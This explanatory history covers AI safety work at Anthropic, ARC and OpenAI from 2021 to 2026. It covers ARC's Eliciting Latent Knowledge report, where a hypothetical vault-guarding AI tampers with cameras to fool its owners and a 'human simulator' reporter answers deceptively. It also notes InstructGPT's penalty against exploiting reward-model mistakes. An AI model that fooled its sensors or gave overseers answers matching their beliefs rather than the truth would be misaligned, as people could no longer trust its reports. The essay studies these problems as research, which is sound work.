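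*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) continued the interpretability work that Chris Olah had led at OpenAI. The researchers tried to recover the procedures inside a language model, as a programmer might reconstruct readable code from a finished program, and they started with the simplest models they could make. A model with no layers can only predict the next word from the current one, so "Barack" suggests "Obama". One layer of attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, lets the model use an earlier word as well. In two-layer models, the researchers found components they named induction heads, which look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

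Induction heads explained how these tiny models learn from examples in a prompt, the same ability that had made GPT-3 useful. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each also contains a second kind of component, which the researchers left out of their small models because they understood it much less well. They did not need a frontier model for this work, although they planned to check their findings on larger models.

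### The race objection

Many people who worry about AI think founding another leading laboratory was a mistake. Two companies at the frontier have more reason than one to train bigger models quickly and release them early. Competitors learn what is possible from every impressive result, and investors make it harder to stop. The founders had already helped start one such race with GPT-3, which encouraged other laboratories to build large models. According to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, they also felt pressed for time when they left, because the scaling laws implied that competing would cost more every year. If Anthropic's existence makes everyone move faster, being more careful than OpenAI may not make up for it.

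The force of this objection depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. By March 2022, Dario Amodei could name large language models from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, and he mentioned others in China, South Korea and Israel. Many developers were evidently competing, but most of them had started after GPT-3, so the list also supports the critics.

When the Future of Life Institute asked about the race, Amodei called it "definitely a balance" and said Anthropic needed large models but should not build ones far bigger than other laboratories' or stir up excitement about them. Amodei also said it should publish its safety research and set an example. Daniela Amodei wanted outside rules as well. She had worked at Stripe, a closely regulated payments company, and was amazed that AI had so little regulation.

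The founders kept to this at first. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude, its chatbot, for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Commercial competition came soon afterwards. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. In November it raised $81 billion on the stock market and had commitments to spend $900 billion on computing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The market side of such a company probably now makes up more than a quarter of it.

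Amodei's argument has changed too. In 2022 he wanted Anthropic to stay close to the frontier without racing ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a company can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the trade has been worthwhile, but the critics were right about the acceleration.

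In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), when shareholders had just paid for growth. A month earlier Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, so the delay was more than he expected. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research and an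 international deal. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small.

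## What did Christiano found, and what alignment work remained at OpenAI?

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, a month after Anthropic's founders. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him that December, he had a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data, and had eventually run OpenAI's language model alignment team. After leaving, he spent a few months planning, doing some theoretical research, setting up the Alignment Research Center and taking time off. On 27 April, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working on the center full-time.

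At first ARC was just Christiano, working on theory. He thought there was a good chance that the work would greatly improve alignment within a few years and that leading laboratories would use the results. He also planned to test the resulting ideas and help laboratories adopt them.

### Why Christiano left

Three days after the announcement, Christiano began answering questions online in *AMA*. When someone asked why so many people had left OpenAI at about the same time, he replied that he had mostly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He had always expected to return to such work, and would probably have done so sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

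Christiano said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he had left when others did. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less reason to stay and more to gain from talking to people outside. The departures had also shaken up OpenAI's safety work, and he felt it was a good time to hand over his team, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation. He did not want to speak for the others.

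Christiano's answer did not mention Sam Altman, Microsoft or commercial products, which feature heavily in accounts of why the Amodeis left. He may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, but he also recommended OpenAI as a place to work, which he did not need to do. He had spent years there building a team to apply the best available alignment methods to the best available models. He thought such teams mattered because laboratories might fail at alignment simply by doing a poor job under pressure, and because any big new idea would need people who could test and apply it. He said the team still existed under Jan Leike and that OpenAI had started some similar efforts.

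Christiano agreed with much of Anthropic's case for working on large models but chose to do different work. He saw about a 50-50 chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that "looks on paper like it should just work." Most people around him thought this was unlikely but were glad he was trying.

ARC was inexpensive to run. In December 2021 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, who worked almost entirely with pen and paper and hoped to hire one or two more people (Christiano and Xu, 2021, *ARC is hiring!*). By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given ARC a little over $260,000, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic raised in its first round.

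### The diamond in the vault

ARC's first major report concerns how to get an AI system to reveal things it has worked out but that people cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a camera and a vast number of devices for stopping thieves. The owner cannot operate the devices, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would judge good, then carries it out.

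Some sequences produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe. They might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. Extra cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and his co-authors also disliked the idea that an owner would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

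However, a predictor that correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations. The report calls this latent knowledge. To extract it, the owner could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People could train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, and hope that it would also answer honestly in hard ones.

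But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" differ only in the last case below.

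| Case | Truth | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a weak AI stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a weak AI tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No | No |
| Later: a strong AI tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

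### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC treats research as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training a model. The breaker describes a situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. The builder then has to revise the proposal or show that the situation makes no sense. In the report, the breaker keeps finding situations that defeat the builder's proposals.

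Suppose a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the videos truthfully. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would now get the answer wrong in training, so the proposal deals with the simplest human simulator. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does perfectly in training but still fails when a more capable AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

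The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing science. But gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, may find useful patterns with far fewer resources than scientists need to explain them. Teaching people everything the predictor has learned could therefore take far more resources than training it. ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more resources than building an unsafe system.

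Another proposal skips the science and searches directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. People would adopt that model and use it to label the videos. In the worst case, though, the best model contains nothing that obviously corresponds to a diamond or a robber. The report compares this to aliens handing people the computer code that simulates our universe. The code contains everything, but someone still has to work out which part of it is the diamond. The report calls this problem ontology identification.

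They also tried to make training favor honest reporters over dishonest ones that fit the data equally well, and found counterexamples to those methods too. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to try, described the problem as "currently unsolved in the worst case". Christiano and his co-authors had hoped to make significant progress towards a solution, or to have a clear sense of why the problem was hard, by the end of 2022.

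Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had two reasons for rejecting a method over a situation that might never arise. They feared that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find new ones, and they thought they could work faster on simple invented cases than on messy real systems. The center acknowledges on its website that this approach may miss methods that would work because of some structure that realistic models share. The diamond example shows convincingly that accurate answers in training do not guarantee honest answers later, but it does not show how often a real model would turn into a human simulator.

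### ARC's theory work in 2025 and 2026

ARC later formed a team to test what AI models could do, which became a separate organisation, METR. ARC's theorists moved towards predicting a model's behaviour from its parameters. In 2025 they settled on a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out. They wanted to improve on the ordinary way of estimating how often a model does something, which is to run it on many random inputs and count.

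Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to expect to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with something like a million inputs and multiply the results. Neyman and his colleagues called the example simplistic. They expected the structure of real models to be too complicated for people to understand, and wanted an algorithm to use an explanation that might be as large as the model itself.

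ARC has since done this for one simple kind of network. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. For a network of fixed depth with n units in each layer, sampling to within an error of about ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's method takes time proportional to at most n/ε², under certain conditions on ε. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often wasn't faster in practice, though, because the researchers had not tuned it for real hardware.

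The networks in that result have random parameters, so they have not learned anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no comparable general method for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. In June 2026, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described how ARC hoped to watch a model's structure form during training and use it to improve the estimates. It said that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Work on detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, as the SmartVault does when it tampers with the camera, was "mostly on the back burner".

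ARC has been fairly open about these weaknesses. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Jacob Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi on the difficulties ARC faced. Hilton had also written about misconceptions about OpenAI in 2022.

Christiano spent some time away, working on AI safety for the US government, and came back in 2026 as ARC's executive director. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation would not be much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, to which he gave less than even odds. Overall, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI could do the researchers' work better than they could. If it was going to fail,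 he thought there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. The 10% is not directly comparable with his 50-50 estimate from 2021, which was about whether a suitable algorithm was possible at all.

In September 2026 Christiano also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI over the next three years, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

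### Leike's team

Leike, who took over from Christiano in early 2021, had a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory and had built early versions of RLHF at DeepMind, according to his profile from MATS, a research training programme. He later said he joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for alignment research.

Leike had also worked on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, as Filan notes. In this approach, AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge unaided. ARC argued in its report that such assistants would not solve the diamond problem in the worst case, even if they worked as intended. Christiano and Leike were thus pursuing rather different approaches, though Christiano thought both were worth trying.

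Leike could build on earlier work at OpenAI because Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe, who had worked with Christiano on training language models to summarise text, were still there.

### InstructGPT

The team's first large result under Leike appeared in March 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, tried to fix an awkward feature of GPT-3. It had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a request with more requests of the same kind instead of doing what the user wanted. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained new models, called InstructGPT, in three steps:

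1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, many of which came from customers of OpenAI's API. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, using the same formula for comparing two scores as the 2017 work on Atari games and robots.
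3. The language model practised writing answers that the reward model would score highly.

Too much practice can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the third step includes a penalty. In its basic form, the model tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave after the first step. The number β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely loses about 2.3β points, so it has to be good enough to make up for that.

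The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

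InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the researchers' tests, and it produced more toxic text when asked to, because it was better at following instructions, including bad ones. The method also rewards whatever the contractors judge to be good, so it does nothing to rule out ARC's human simulator on questions that the contractors could not judge correctly.

InstructGPT was an alignment project that also improved OpenAI's product, and OpenAI had already made these models the default on its API in January 2022. Critics of the company's commercial turn could reasonably say that this was the kind of safety research most likely to continue there, but the project also shows that OpenAI had not given up on alignment.

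### How much safety research OpenAI lost

By Hilton's count, most of OpenAI's alignment team stayed, so the claim that the departures emptied OpenAI of safety researchers is false if it refers to that team. The team completed an influential project within about fifteen months of the split. Karen Hao also reports in her book that OpenAI hired more people for its safety work after Anthropic's founders left.

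InstructGPT is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because two of its 20 authors, Amanda Askell and Christiano, had contributed while at OpenAI but had moved to Anthropic and ARC by the time it was published. Christiano was one of the primary authors, and the project built on methods he had spent years developing at OpenAI. New recruits could not immediately replace that experience, and most of OpenAI's interpretability research had stopped. OpenAI had also lost the two vice presidents who had overseen safety and could argue for it among the company's leaders. The departures therefore did more damage to OpenAI's leadership and to particular areas of research than the size of the alignment team suggests.

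Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had taken second place to "shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic, The Decoder reported. He now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.
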